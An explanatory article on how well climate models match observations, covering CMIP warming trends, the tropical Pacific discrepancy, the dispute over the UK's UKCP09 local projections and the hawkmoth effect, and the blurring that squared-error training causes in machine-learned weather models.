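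| Models | Average warming rate since 1970 | Observed warming in recent years |
|---|---|---|
| CMIP3, run around 2004 | close to observed | above the range for trends starting after about 2002 to 2004 |
| CMIP5, run around 2011 | about 10% faster than observed | above the range over the past 18 years |
| CMIP6, run around 2020 | about 23% faster than observed | slightly above the average |
| CMIP6 without the "hot models" | comparable to observed | within the range |

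In the hot models, a group within CMIP6, doubling carbon dioxide eventually causes more than 5 °C of warming. By the budget equation, their k must be below about 0.8. For the global temperature projections in its 2021 report, the IPCC made its own assessment instead of using the plain CMIP6 average, and the result was closer to CMIP5. Hausfather and co-authors later got a similar result by leaving out models whose transient response was too strong.

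Over the past 15 years, the world warmed at about 0.4 °C per decade, compared with about 0.2 °C for much of the period since 1970. If the faster rate lasts, the hot models may prove more realistic than they seemed. Hausfather thinks internal variability probably explains part of the faster warming, because the 15 years began with a strong La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño, and ended soon after an El Niño. He puts the human-caused rate at about 0.27 °C per decade, which fits the CMIP6 models when the hot ones are excluded.

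Between 1998 and 2012 warming appeared to slow down, and some people concluded that the models were too warm. Part of the gap between models and observations came from changes in how ships and buoys measured the sea, and much of the rest disappeared in later years. That is a reason for caution about the recent gap between observations and CMIP5, which is larger and in the opposite direction, with observations warmer than the models. Hausfather thinks it is too early to say how much of it will last.

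The planet's energy imbalance also rose sharply in 2023. Ko Tsuchida showed at a 2026 conference that models produce similar jumps (CMIP, 2026). The main contributors were a change from a prolonged La Niña to El Niño and external forcing. So an extreme year is not by itself evidence that the models are wrong, although they may produce such jumps too rarely.

### Twenty-seven trends and their grades

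Simpson and colleagues reviewed comparisons of simulations with observations for many quantities besides global temperature. The simulations start in 1850 and use the known history of greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions, air pollution and other forcings, so wrong guesses about emissions barely affect the comparisons. But modellers know much of the record while they build their models, so the simulations are not blind predictions.

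The review sorts 27 quantities into four grades. Ten are successes, meaning that most models get both the direction and size of a substantial observed trend right. Seven are partial successes, where most models get the direction and general structure right but not the size. Six are discrepancies, where models and observations disagree. Four are uncertain because the observations are doubtful, internal variability is too large for a firm conclusion, or the models may agree for the wrong reasons. The list contains quantities that researchers had chosen to study, so these proportions can't be used to score the models.

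| Grade | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Total water vapour in the atmosphere | Models reproduce the rise |
| Success | Intensity of extreme rainfall worldwide | Broad agreement on the increase, less certain by region |
| Partial success | Rainfall contrast between wet and dry parts of the tropics | Observed increase larger than in most simulations |
| Partial success | Temperature of the tropical lower atmosphere | Most simulations warm too much |
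| Discrepancy | Winter jet stream over the North Atlantic | Models miss its strengthening since 1951 |
| Discrepancy | Summer high-pressure systems over Greenland | Models miss their recent increase |
| Uncertain | Strength of the Hadley circulation | Models weaken it; reconstructions strengthen it but may be wrong |
| Uncertain | Winter temperature in central Eurasia | Weak warming, at the edge of the simulated range |

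The Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, shows why climate models have to be graded separately on each quantity. The models succeed on its width, since they and observations now agree on how far its edges have moved towards the poles, but its strength is uncertain.

Even the coarse models of the 1970s and 1980s correctly predicted that the Arctic would warm more than the rest of the world and that land would warm more than the ocean. The measured Arctic warming lies within the simulated range, but models may underestimate the ratio of Arctic to global warming.

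The summer jet stream over Eurasia, a band of fast wind high in the atmosphere, has weakened since 1980. Models reproduce this, and researchers attribute it to changes in aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air. Individual runs vary widely around the average trend, so agreement means that the observed weakening fits both the response to forcing and the amount of chance variation that the models simulate. Regional detail can be predictable if a known forcing pushes it in a consistent direction.

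### The tropical Pacific

The most prominent discrepancy concerns the temperature difference across the equatorial Pacific, where the west is warmer than the east. Most models simulate a decrease in this difference over recent decades as greenhouse gases accumulate, but the observed difference has grown. Simpson and colleagues calculated the trend in the difference from 1979 to 2023, within five degrees of the equator, in 495 simulations. Only one simulation had a trend as large as the central estimate from observations. Only 20 exceeded even the lowest trend among 200 reconstructions of the observed temperatures.

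The real Pacific has only one outcome, which could be an unlikely one. If the simulations gave the true odds, the chance of a trend as large as the central estimate would be about 1 in 500, or 1 in 25 for one as large as the lowest reconstruction. These odds somewhat overstate the evidence against the simulations, because researchers chose this region after noticing that it looked odd. But the mismatch remains when they change the first and last years of the comparison. In Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *A Climate Change Signal in the Tropical Pacific*, the climate scientist Richard Seager says the mismatch has persisted for 27 years and grown.

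A model can make an error like this and still get the global average nearly right, partly because the error affects a small share of the Earth's surface. The eastern tropical Pacific, from 20 degrees south to 20 degrees north and from the middle of the ocean to 80 degrees west, covers about a tenth of the surface. If a model overestimates warming there by 0.1 °C per decade and makes no other error, its global average is too high by only about 0.01 °C per decade.

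The true effect is larger, because the region influences clouds and winds elsewhere. CMIP6 simulations with more warming in the eastern Pacific also have more global warming, and Simpson and colleagues infer that the Pacific error probably makes the models warm too much overall. But the real world has warmed more than the simulations would imply, given how little the eastern Pacific has warmed. A model corrected only in the Pacific might therefore warm too slowly, in which case part of the models' success with the global average comes from errors that offset each other.

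Researchers can impose the observed Pacific temperatures on a model to see how the error affects other regions. Thomas, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Climate impacts of tropical Pacific SST trends in boreal winter*, found that this reduced the model's excess warming of the air over the tropics and improved the simulated trends in temperature and rainfall in South Asia, southern Africa and the Americas. Some errors in distant regions therefore come from the error in the Pacific.

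Models have a similar problem in the Southern Ocean around Antarctica, and the two problems may be connected. The ocean's surface has cooled slightly since 1979, while models simulate warming. Antarctic sea ice expanded until it shrank suddenly in recent years, while models simulate a decline. The recent loss brings the sea ice closer to the simulations, but Simpson and colleagues still count the long-term trend as a discrepancy. In experiments that cool the Southern Ocean, the South Pacific cools too. But changes in the tropics also affect the Southern Ocean, so it is hard to tell where the error starts.

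Researchers have proposed several explanations for the error. *Pacific Warming Pattern Discrepancy Linked to Spurious Rainband in Climate Models* (Wills and DiNezio, 2026) connects it to a band of heavy tropical rain that many models place south of the equator, where none exists. Models with less of this false rain simulate more realistic Pacific trends. In a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues, as described by the American climate research programme US CLIVAR, models failed to bring cooler deep water to the surface. In a 2026 experiment reported in the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Warming of Land Masses Leads to Cooling in the Eastern Pacific*, researchers raised carbon dioxide only over land. The eastern Pacific cooled for a few years after a sudden fourfold increase, and for decades when the increase was gradual. *North Atlantic influence reconciling model-observation discrepancy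 in the tropical Pacific warming pattern* (2026) points to the North Atlantic. Several of these mechanisms could operate together, and Simpson and colleagues expected a full explanation to need more than one.

### Dry air and hot summers

Models reproduce the global rise in atmospheric water vapour. They simulate a similar rise near the ground in dry regions, close to the rate at which the air's capacity for vapour increases, which is about 7 per cent per degree of warming. Observations in those regions show no rise on average.

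That error could matter for fire, because the vapour pressure deficit, which correlates with burned area in the western United States, depends on both temperature and water vapour. Suppose dry air can hold 100 units of vapour and contains 30, so the deficit is 70. One degree of warming raises the capacity to 107. If the vapour also rises by 7 per cent, to 32.1, the deficit grows by 7 per cent, to 74.9. If the vapour stays at 30, the deficit grows by 10 per cent, to 77. In this example, a model that got the temperature right but wrongly predicted the rise in vapour would underestimate the growth in the deficit by about 30 per cent.

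In western and central Europe, summers have warmed and dried faster than the global average, and extreme heat has increased more than in typical simulations. Researchers have linked this to changes in atmospheric circulation, which models may not reproduce. In the midwestern United States, the hottest days of the year have warmed less than most models simulate. Possible reasons include internal variability and the spread of intensive farming, which many simulations may not represent adequately. A model's accuracy on the global average is weak evidence that its local projections are reliable.

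### Sea ice that shrinks for the wrong reason

The older CMIP5 models appeared to reproduce the decline of Arctic sea ice. But Rosenblum and Eisenman, whose study Simpson and colleagues cite, found that only the simulations that overestimated global warming matched the observed loss.

Those models lose too little ice per degree of global warming. Suppose the Arctic loses 100 units of ice for each degree and a model loses 75. The model will match the observed loss if it warms by a third too much, and someone who checks only the ice will think it is right. But if the planet warms by two degrees, the Arctic will lose 200 units, while a model given the correct warming will lose only 150.

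Internal variability probably contributed to the observed decline, so the ice lost per degree of warming may overstate the lasting response to warming. Simpson and colleagues therefore grade Arctic sea ice as a partial success and speak of "indications" that the trends are right for the wrong reasons.

Satellite measurements show that the planet's energy imbalance at the top of the atmosphere has grown by 0.45 watts per square metre per decade since 2001. Chen, Merlis and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Earth's Energy Imbalance Trend in the Early 21st Century*, ran ten simulations with each of two high-resolution models. On average, one model produced 25 per cent of the observed trend and the other 55 per cent. Only one run matched the observations, but only because large areas of open water formed in the sea ice off Antarctica, which did not happen in reality.

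The review's finding that models succeed on extreme rainfall may also need rechecking. According to CMIP's account of the 2026 conference, Chad Thackeray reported that models generally reproduce the trends in extreme rainfall when they simulate the ocean themselves, but tend to underestimate them when given observed sea temperatures, which should improve the results. In all these cases, checking a second quantity reveals an error that the first did not show.

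### How to find the cause of a mismatch

A gap between a model and the observed record may come from errors in the model's equations (structural error), badly chosen parameter values, internal variability, wrong inputs, bad observations or an unfair comparison. Simpson and colleagues recommend ruling out the other explanations before attributing the gap to the model's response to forcing.

To account for internal variability, researchers should compare the observed trend with individual model runs, not just the average of many runs. Averaging cancels almost all the fluctuations, while the observed record is a single history that includes them. Running one model many times from different starting states shows how far trends can differ by chance alone. Researchers then need to check that the model's fluctuations are realistic. If they are too small, an otherwise accurate model can appear to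 fail, and if they are too large, almost any outcome will seem compatible with the model.

Storm activity in the northern summer has weakened. CMIP5 models did not reproduce this, but CMIP6 models do. Wrong inputs may explain the earlier failure. One study traced the improvement to better aerosol data, although researchers have so far tested this explanation rigorously in only one model.

An earlier study found that the coldest night of the year was getting colder across the northern middle latitudes, contrary to the models. Blackport and colleagues traced this result to changes in the network of weather stations. From 1990 to 2013, coverage declined in the warmer, southern part of the zone, so the average across the remaining stations fell even though the climate had not cooled. After they corrected for this, the observations showed slight warming, well inside the range of 300 simulations.

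More data can also cast doubt on an apparent discrepancy between models and observations. Four reconstructions of southern winter storms showed far more strengthening than the models did. When other researchers applied the same method to eight reconstructions, the size of the gap depended heavily on which reconstruction they used. Beadling, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) also caution in *Observational Data for Next-Generation Climate Model Evaluation* that a model and a data set may use the same name and units for different quantities.

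If a mismatch remains after these checks, researchers can test parts of the model separately, for example by supplying observed sea temperatures and simulating only the atmosphere. If the simulated trend in clouds or storms then matches observations, the error probably comes from the model's simulated ocean temperatures. Researchers have used such tests to link several errors, including those in low clouds and southern storms, to the tropical Pacific.

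Simpson and colleagues also warn that the published list of discrepancies may be biased. Failures are probably easier to publish than successes, and the more variables, regions and periods researchers compare, the more mismatches they will find by chance. A perfect model given 20 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The warning applies less to the Pacific, where several groups have found the same large error, than to a newly reported mismatch in one region and season. Successes also need checking, as the sea ice case shows.

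### What finer grids have improved

Most CMIP6 models divide the atmosphere into boxes about 100 kilometres across. They also can't simulate ocean eddies, which are swirling currents a few tens of kilometres wide, so they approximate the eddies' effects with simplified formulas. These approximations are one source of structural model error that a finer grid can reduce.

Kang, Putrasahan and colleagues (2026), in *Km-scale coupled simulation and model–observation SST trend discrepancy*, used the ICON model with a grid spacing of 5 kilometres in the ocean and 10 in the atmosphere. The model reproduced the observed cooling in both the Southern Ocean and the southeastern tropical Pacific from 1979 to 2014. Of 714 conventional simulations, fewer than ten had the combined trend shown by two of the observational data sets. ICON also produced 0.56 °C of global warming over the period, which closely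 matched the warming in the ERA5 reconstruction.

In the simulation, stronger westerly winds around Antarctica changed the ocean currents. Eddies carried less heat towards the pole, and the current that circles the continent carried the excess heat away to other ocean basins. The Pacific part of the Southern Ocean therefore cooled, even though it was receiving more heat from the air. Winds then spread the cooling north towards Chile and Peru, where the colder water helped low clouds form. The clouds reflected sunlight, which cooled the water further. This cloud response is too weak in most conventional models. ICON's was stronger than in most models, but still a third weaker than observations indicate.

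The result comes from one run, which could have matched observations partly by luck. Kang and colleagues estimated how easily that could happen using a 110-year simulation under constant 1950 conditions. ICON's cooling was near the edge of the range that internal variability produced in that simulation, so forcing probably contributed, but chance remains possible. ICON also makes the equatorial Pacific too cold, which leaves the western Pacific too dry, and it extends the southeastern cooling too far west.

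Larger sets of runs give mixed results. *High-Resolution Modeling Confirms a La Niña-like Forced Sea Level Response in CESM* (Fasullo and Nerem, 2026) examined ten simulations with a grid of 0.1° in the ocean and 0.25° in the atmosphere. The simulations matched 30 years of satellite measurements of regional sea level much better than a coarser version of the same model did. Since all ten share the same forcing, their common pattern is better evidence of a forced response than the pattern in a single run. But *Remote Influences of Land Surface Temperature and their Implications* (2026) reports that ten runs of CM4X, another high-resolution model, generally fail to reproduce the Pacific trends. Kang and colleagues also cite a comparison of seven models in which finer grids did not consistently help, perhaps because some of the grids were still too coarse to resolve eddies near Antarctica.

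Grid size matters for other quantities too. *Coarse climate model grids underestimate coastal humid-heat extremes* (2026) found this underestimate around the Arabian Peninsula. For the worldwide pattern of air temperature, Brunner, Ghosh and Haimberger compared kilometre-scale models with 150 models from the past three decades. One of the kilometre-scale models outperformed the best CMIP6 model, while others still had considerable errors. They concluded that finer grids might be necessary for better models but would not be sufficient. Finer grids also take much more computing time, so a research centre that chooses one can do fewer runs, and it needs many runs to separate the effects of forcing from chance variation.

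That separation affects what to expect next in the Pacific. If the cooling in the east was mostly internal variability, it should eventually reverse and add to global warming. If forcing caused much of it, as Wills and DiNezio, and Fasullo and Nerem, suggest, it could continue for longer. Kang and colleagues expect the eastern Pacific to eventually start warming faster than the west, but possibly later than conventional models project.

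## The dispute over the United Kingdom's local climate projections

A water company planning a reservoir needs to know how much rain will fall in its own area, and the global average temperature is little help. In 2009 the United Kingdom published climate projections for such users, known as UKCP09. They gave probabilities for changes in local temperature, rain and cloud up to 2100 on a grid of 25-kilometre squares, so London and Oxford could have different projections. For example, the central estimate for summer rainfall in central London under medium emissions was a fall of 20 to 30 per cent.

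Frigg, Smith and Stainforth (2015), in *An assessment of the foundational assumptions in high-resolution climate projections*, argued that decision-makers should not trust these probabilities. They accepted global warming and noted that the IPCC had confidence in climate models at continental scales and above, but they questioned whether the models' success at those scales could support claims about much finer detail.

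### From 297 simulations to a probability for London

UKCP09 started from HadCM3, a global model from the Met Office's Hadley Centre with grid boxes about 300 kilometres across in middle latitudes. To save computing time, the scientists did most of their runs with HadSM3, a version whose ocean is 50 metres deep everywhere and has a prescribed flow of heat instead of currents.

The model has hundreds of parameters, many of which represent processes too small for the grid, such as cloud formation. Experts chose the 31 they thought mattered most and gave a plausible range for each. The scientists ran HadSM3 280 times with different combinations, and later added 17 runs of the full HadCM3. Trying every combination of just two values per parameter would have taken 2³¹ runs, or more than two billion, so they used an emulator, a statistical formula fitted to the existing runs. It estimates what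 the model would produce with untried settings, and how uncertain each estimate is.

Even the best settings leave structural model error, so UKCP09 added an allowance for it:

true climate = model output at the best settings + discrepancy

Because nobody can measure the discrepancy for a future climate, the scientists estimated it by comparing HadSM3 with 12 other climate models. For each model, they found the HadSM3 settings that matched it most closely and recorded the remaining difference. They used the 12 differences to estimate the average and spread of the discrepancy, and assumed that the discrepancy followed a bell curve.

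They then used Bayes' theorem to weight the settings by past performance:

weight of a setting ∝ its plausibility beforehand × the probability of the past observations if that setting is right

Each setting also gave a range of future climates once the discrepancy was included, and averaging these ranges with the weights produced a single set of probabilities. A regional model then added detail on the 25-kilometre grid. The HadSM3 runs gave only the eventual response to doubled carbon dioxide, so a scaling procedure spread the changes over the century.

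### The assumptions behind the probabilities

The discrepancy can correct the model only if the model is already fairly close to the real climate. Frigg and colleagues doubted that it was. They cited a 2004 study that compared 53 versions of HadSM3 with observations of 32 climate variables. Each version was, on average across the variables, five to eight standard deviations from the observed mean, and on some variables the error exceeded 20 standard deviations. A standard deviation here reflects how much a variable normally fluctuates, so a small error in a steady variable can amount to many standard deviations. But errors this large would be almost impossible if the model were right and the assumed bell curve held.

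They also pointed out that the average global temperatures simulated for the twentieth century differ by as much as 3 °C between models, although all the models simulate warming. A model that starts a degree too warm may still warm by the right amount globally, but it is less likely to do so locally, because snow and ice melt at a fixed temperature. If a model has the wrong amount of snow in a region, it will also have the wrong feedback from melting there.

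The next assumption is that the distance between HadSM3 and 12 other models is a good guide to its distance from reality. This fails if all the models share an error. Suppose every model predicts a 15 to 25 per cent decrease in summer rain, but they all misrepresent the stationary highs that divert storms away from Britain, and correcting this would change the predicted decrease to 5 per cent. Comparing the models would not reveal the error. UKCP09's scientific report acknowledged shared errors and described its estimate of the discrepancy as a likely lower bound. Frigg and colleagues replied that the probabilities might be centred on the wrong value as well as being too narrow, in which case widening the range would not correct its centre.

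Frigg and colleagues also object to the emulator because of how it depends on the starting state. If every run starts from the same state, the emulator describes the results for that state only. If the runs start from several states, the same model settings give several results, and the emulator has no single surface to fit. Treating the starting state as another input would add tens of thousands of dimensions, with only about 300 runs to cover them. Using several starting states is more workable than Frigg and colleagues suggest, because statisticians can fit a smooth average through scattered points, but they would still need repeated runs to measure the scatter.

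UKCP09 had few such runs. Its report showed three HadCM3 simulations with the same emissions but different starting conditions. Averaged over 30 years, two still gave increases of about 30 per cent over Birmingham, while the third gave just over 10 per cent. The report stated that the final probabilities included this internal variability, but Frigg and colleagues could not find an explanation of how.

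Another assumption is hidden in the phrase "plausibility beforehand". UKCP09 treated values in the middle three-quarters of each expert range as equally likely, with the probability falling to zero at the ends. The resulting probabilities depend on which quantity is used to describe a process. One parameter, for example, is the speed at which ice falls out of clouds, but one could equally well use the time the ice stays in the cloud, which is inversely proportional to the speed. If the speed lies between 0.5 and 2 in some unit, the chance that it is below 1 is one third when all speeds are equally likely and two thirds when all times are. The UKCP09 scientists tried two other distributions, one of them 15 per cent wider, and found modest effects. Frigg and colleagues considered these alternatives too similar to the original to settle the matter.

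The regional model took its boundary conditions from the global model, so it could not correct the global model's errors. An internal review of UKCP09, led by Hoskins, made the same point and cited stationary high-pressure systems over Europe as an example of what the global model represented poorly.

An anonymous referee objected that the scientists behind UKCP09 already knew about these problems and had never meant people to rely on the numbers. The reports contain many caveats, but they also describe the projections as appropriate for informing decisions on adaptation, and UKCP09 came with worked examples on flood management, forestry and the overheating of buildings. The arguments against the projections show that the method gives little reason to believe the probability attached to the figure for London, though, as Frigg and colleagues acknowledge, they do not show that the figure is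 wrong.

### A fish pond with a slightly wrong equation

A year earlier, in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014), Frigg and Smith had made the much more general claim that even the slightest structural error in a nonlinear model compromises its probability forecasts. They called this the hawkmoth effect, a name that Erica Thompson had introduced in 2013 by analogy with the butterfly effect. An ensemble can represent uncertainty about the starting state, but they argued that no similar remedy exists for an error in the equations.

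Their example is a pond of fish that breed weekly. Let x be the population as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. The forecaster's model is the logistic map, a standard example of chaos:

next week's x = 4x(1 − x)

The pond really follows a slightly different equation:

next week's x = 0.9 × 4x(1 − x) + 0.1 × (16/5) × x(1 − 2x² + x³)

In simpler terms, if m is the model's value for next week, the true value is m − 0.02 × m(1 − m). The correction is largest when m is one half, where it equals 0.005, so the model's one-week forecasts are never wrong by more than half a per cent of the full range. The table shows the results of both equations starting from x = 0.2.

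| Week | Model | True pond |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.635 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.790 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.896 |
| 7 | 0.113 | 0.370 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.931 |

The logistic map doubles a small error every week on average. An error of 0.005 in the first week would reach 0.64 after seven doublings, which is why the forecast fails at about week eight. Chaos amplifies the error just as it would with an imperfect starting state, but here the equation introduces the first error and adds a new one every week.

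Frigg and colleagues then tested probability forecasts. They took 1,024 possible starting states close to the true one and ran them all through both equations. The two sets of results overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. At that point, the true equation's forecast still covered the actual population, while the other forecast gave it almost no probability. In 2,048 repetitions with different starting states, the two forecasts broadly agreed at week eight in only about a quarter of cases, and in nearly half they were about as far apart as in the first test.

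Smaller errors can also be costly. In a second experiment, the forecaster opens a casino and sets the odds from the model's four-week forecasts, which look good. Nine gamblers with £1,000 each follow simple rules, such as always betting a tenth of their money on outcomes within a certain range of odds. They have no information that the casino lacks. After 2,500 rounds, seven had at least ten times their original money and two were broke. Frigg and colleagues repeated the game from 2,048 starts with a casino that had £1 million, and it lasted at most 40 rounds.

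Real casinos and insurers build in a margin, but this casino had none. Frigg and colleagues propose what is in effect a margin for model error. The forecaster sets a minimum probability and never prices an outcome below it, however unlikely the model makes that outcome. With a minimum of 20 per cent, the casino stayed in business. At that minimum, an outcome with a model probability of 95 per cent is still priced at 95 per cent, but its opposite is priced at 20 per cent instead of 5. The prices add up to more than 100 per cent, so they are no longer probabilities.

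### The pond's long-run average

In the same example, however, Frigg and colleagues found that the two forecasts were similar again at weeks 16 and 32, as both approached the pond's long-run statistics, which are aggregate quantities.

Under the logistic map, the share of time that the population spends near a value x is proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)). To a first approximation, the correction in the true equation multiplies this by 1 + 0.01 × (1 − 2x), a change of at most 1 per cent. The model's long-run average of 0.5 is within about half a per cent of the true average, which is about 0.4975, even though the model is useless for predicting week eight.

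Frigg and colleagues accept the similarity in this case but argue that one cannot expect it in general. They add that the real climate has no fixed long-run statistics because its forcing keeps changing. Their first point is sound, since the averages of some chaotic systems jump when a parameter changes slightly. Changing forcing makes the calculation harder but does not rule it out. In Lorenz's system, an increase in heating shifted the averages smoothly.

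### Do small model errors usually have large effects?

To extend the claim beyond fish, Frigg and colleagues used the mathematics of structural stability. A system is structurally stable if any sufficiently small change to its equations leaves its trajectories equivalent to the old ones. Trajectories are equivalent if the states of the two systems can be matched continuously, one to one, so that each trajectory of the first becomes a trajectory of the second. In two dimensions, nearly every system is close to a stable one. In 1966 Stephen Smale proved that this is not true in higher dimensions, where some systems have no stable system near them. Frigg and colleagues concluded that modellers should assume their models are structurally unstable until they can show otherwise. They acknowledged that they had a plausibility argument but no proof that this instability would make probability forecasts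 diverge.

Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) were the first to reply, in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) gave the most mathematical response, in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*. They accept that model error sometimes destroys a forecast faster than ordinary chaos does, but argue that the theorems do not show this is common and that the logistic map is not typical.

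Smale's theorem does not mean that most systems are unstable, just as the absence of numbers greater than 1 close to 0 does not mean that most numbers are less than 1. *Climate modelling and structural stability* (Lam 2021), an assessment of the dispute, describes two further problems that the critics raise. The first is that a lack of structural stability has no equivalent of the Lyapunov exponent, which can be used to calculate when a forecast of a chaotic system will fail. One therefore cannot infer from it how large the errors will become or how soon. The second is that the theorem covers a vast class of equations, and the instability may come from changes that no climate modeller would make.

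The fish pond shows how loose the connection is. Both of its equations describe a single hump that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, and both allow every possible sequence of weeks above and below one half. Matching the states that produce the same sequence makes the two systems equivalent in Smale's sense. For every true trajectory, the model also has one that starts slightly differently and stays within about 0.005 of it for ever. Other small changes to the logistic map would break this equivalence, but the change that made the eight-week forecast fail does not. A forecast can therefore fail without any change in the type of dynamics, so the theorems about stability do not explain the example they were meant to generalise.

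Frigg and Smith rejected the criticisms and restated their position in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022). They argue that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle how useful its probability forecasts can be to decision-makers. This is narrower than the 2014 claim, which applied to any nonlinear model with the slightest error. It leaves open which climate models are unstable and over what period the instability would matter.

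Lam thinks both sides agree that structural error can be a serious problem and disagree mainly about how common it is. It can matter a great deal if the model and the real climate have different types of dynamics, for example if their attractors are structured differently. But hardly any rigorous results exist for models as large as those used for climate. Lam therefore recommends checking whether a particular projection is stable enough for its purpose, rather than requiring every model to be structurally stable, which would probably disqualify most of them.

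### Which projections are at risk

The pond forecast gives the population in a given week, whereas UKCP09's main projections give statistics for 30-year periods under an assumed path of emissions. They are therefore closer to what Lorenz called predictions of the second kind. Frigg and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the hawkmoth effect threatens forecasts of precise values at particular times, and the probabilities attached to them, but that forecasts of broader features may remain reliable. By that criterion, the pond example is weak evidence against projections of 30-year averages.

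The objections from 2015 are stronger and do not depend on the hawkmoth effect. They concern large, known errors in models, which can distort an average in any system, chaotic or not. Heat transfers cancel out in the global mean temperature, but not in a 25-kilometre square. Summer rainfall there depends on the paths of storms, and models have failed to reproduce several observed changes in the circulation around the North Atlantic and Europe. Projections of local temperature probably fall between these two in reliability, because general warming raises it almost everywhere but a lasting change in the winds can increase or reduce the rise. Projections of extremes, such as the wettest winter day, depend on both the circulation and small-scale processes that the global model could not represent.

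### Adequate for a purpose

Every climate model is false in some respects. The philosopher Wendy Parker argued in 2009 that scientists should ask whether a model is adequate for a stated purpose rather than whether it is true. A London Underground map is suitable for choosing a train but not for planning a walk, because it gets distances badly wrong. Similarly, HadCM3 might be adequate for estimating global warming to within half a degree but not for estimating London's summer rain to within 10 per cent.

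A match with past data then counts as evidence only if it is relevant to the purpose. For a quantity that nobody has yet observed, such as London's rainfall in the 2080s, the evidence has to be indirect.

Scientists can test the processes that produce a projected quantity. If a model correctly simulates how warm air takes up water, and how heavy rain responds in warm years, its projection of heavier rain gains support. Lam regards understanding these processes as crucial for confidence in projections. But a projection relies on many processes at once, and scientists cannot test a missing process that nobody has thought of. Frigg and colleagues argue that over long periods a model must be close to reality in every variable that could affect the one of interest.

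Agreement among models is also evidence, and its strength depends on how independent their errors are. If 12 models have equally large, independent errors, averaging them cuts the typical error by 71 per cent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts it by only 26 per cent, and adding more such models could never cut it by more than 29 per cent. Climate models share simplifications and limits on computing power. For instance, all those available in 2009 flattened mountain ranges such as the Andes. The 12 models were the ones that existed, and nobody had chosen them to represent the possible ways of modelling the climate.

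UKCP09 relied on past success with similar quantities when it weighted settings by their fit to observations. This evidence is less direct than it may seem, because the future climate will be outside the range of those observations, and errors that cancelled in the past, as in the simulations of Arctic sea ice, may no longer cancel. It is also hard to say what makes two quantities similar. Success in another region with the same kind of storms would be better evidence about London's rain than success with the global mean.

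Frigg and colleagues also note that a multi-model average can be more accurate than any single model and still not be accurate enough, so ranking models cannot show that any of them is adequate. They want projections to include a limit on how far ahead users can trust them, set separately for each quantity, scale and averaging period.

### The projections that replaced UKCP09

The Met Office released a new set of projections, UKCP18, in November 2018. It still has probabilities on a 25-kilometre grid, now based on updated evidence that includes newer climate models. It also includes several sets of individual simulations. The global set has 28 simulations on a 60-kilometre grid, about half from versions of a newer Hadley Centre model and the rest from other centres' models. The regional set has 12 simulations on a 12-kilometre grid, and in 2019 the Met Office added a local set of 12 on a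 2.2-kilometre grid.

The finest grid, at 2.2 kilometres, changes the physics as well as adding detail. A model at this scale can simulate large thunderstorms directly, whereas coarser models need simplified formulas for them, so its short, intense summer downpours are more realistic. However, the local model still takes its large-scale weather from a coarser model, so the Hoskins review's objection still applies to anything that depends on storm tracks or stationary highs. All 12 local simulations also depend on a single Hadley Centre global model, so their spread does not cover the differences between modelling centres.

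The official guidance describes the probabilities as a measure of how strongly the available evidence supports each outcome. They are conditional on the emissions scenario and the method, and the guidance warns that the real climate could fall outside the published range. Users who follow that advice will treat the range as a set of cases to plan for, rather than calculate the exact height of a flood wall from its 90th percentile.

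## Machine-learned models that follow the weather but can lose its statistics

Physics-based climate models stop predicting individual storms accurately within weeks, but they can go on producing realistic weather for centuries. The best models that learn from past data now often forecast the coming days more accurately than physics-based models, but some learned models make the weather too smooth, react too weakly to tiny disturbances, or drift into impossible states in a long run. Much of this comes from what their developers train them to do.

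### How squared error blurs a forecast

A learned weather model is a neural network, a formula with a very large number of adjustable values. It takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and returns the state some hours later. Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe the usual recipe. Developers take about 40 years of a reconstruction such as ERA5 and divide it into pairs of states 6 to 24 hours apart. They then adjust the network to make its error over all the pairs as small as possible, and the usual measure of error is the squared difference:

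training error = average of (predicted state − actual state)²

To forecast further ahead, the network takes its own output as its next input. A ten-day forecast in 6-hour steps runs the network 40 times.

Squared error has a side effect whenever the starting data allow more than one future. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a town, and tomorrow's temperature there will be 10 °C in one case and 20 °C in the other. The expected squared error of a forecast f is:

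½(f − 10)² + ½(f − 20)² = (f − 15)² + 25

If the temperature is equally likely to be 10 or 20 °C, a forecast of 15 °C has an expected squared error of 25, while a forecast of either 10 or 20 has one of 50. The best forecast by this measure is therefore a temperature that will not occur. Similarly, if a strong storm could follow either of two tracks, minimising the squared error at every point of the map produces a weak, blurred storm spread across both, unlike the weather on any real day.

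*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the output of such a network as an estimate of the average of the possible futures. Predicting an average makes the extremes weaker. Some networks, including Pangu-Weather, minimise the absolute error instead, which favours the median, also a single compromise value.

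Training over several steps in a row can make the problem worse. Brolly (2026), in *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures*, proves that the average squared error at any lead time has three parts:

error = (gap between the model's average and the true average)² + the model's own variance + a constant

The second part penalises a model for producing varied forecasts. In the example, a model that picks 10 or 20 at random has exactly the right statistics, but its expected error is 50, twice that of a constant 15. At long lead times the starting state no longer helps predict the outcome, so the true average becomes the long-term average, and a model that forecasts this average every day has the lowest expected error. The same adjustable values govern every step, so training to reduce error at long lead times also smooths the early part of the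 forecast. Brolly shows that absolute error and similar measures lead to the same loss of variation.

### Tiny errors that grow too slowly

Selz and Craig reported in 2023 that Pangu-Weather did not reproduce the butterfly effect. Tiny disturbances grew much more slowly in the learned model than in reality, according to Sidik's (2023) summary in the magazine *Eos*, *AI meets its match*. In their 2026 follow-up, Selz and Craig found the same fault in newer models of quite different designs, including GenCast, which generates ensembles, and NeuralGCM, which combines a neural network with physical equations.

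However, when starting errors are as large as today's, differences between forecasts grow at similar rates in learned and physics-based models, so the fault does little harm to current forecasts of large weather patterns.

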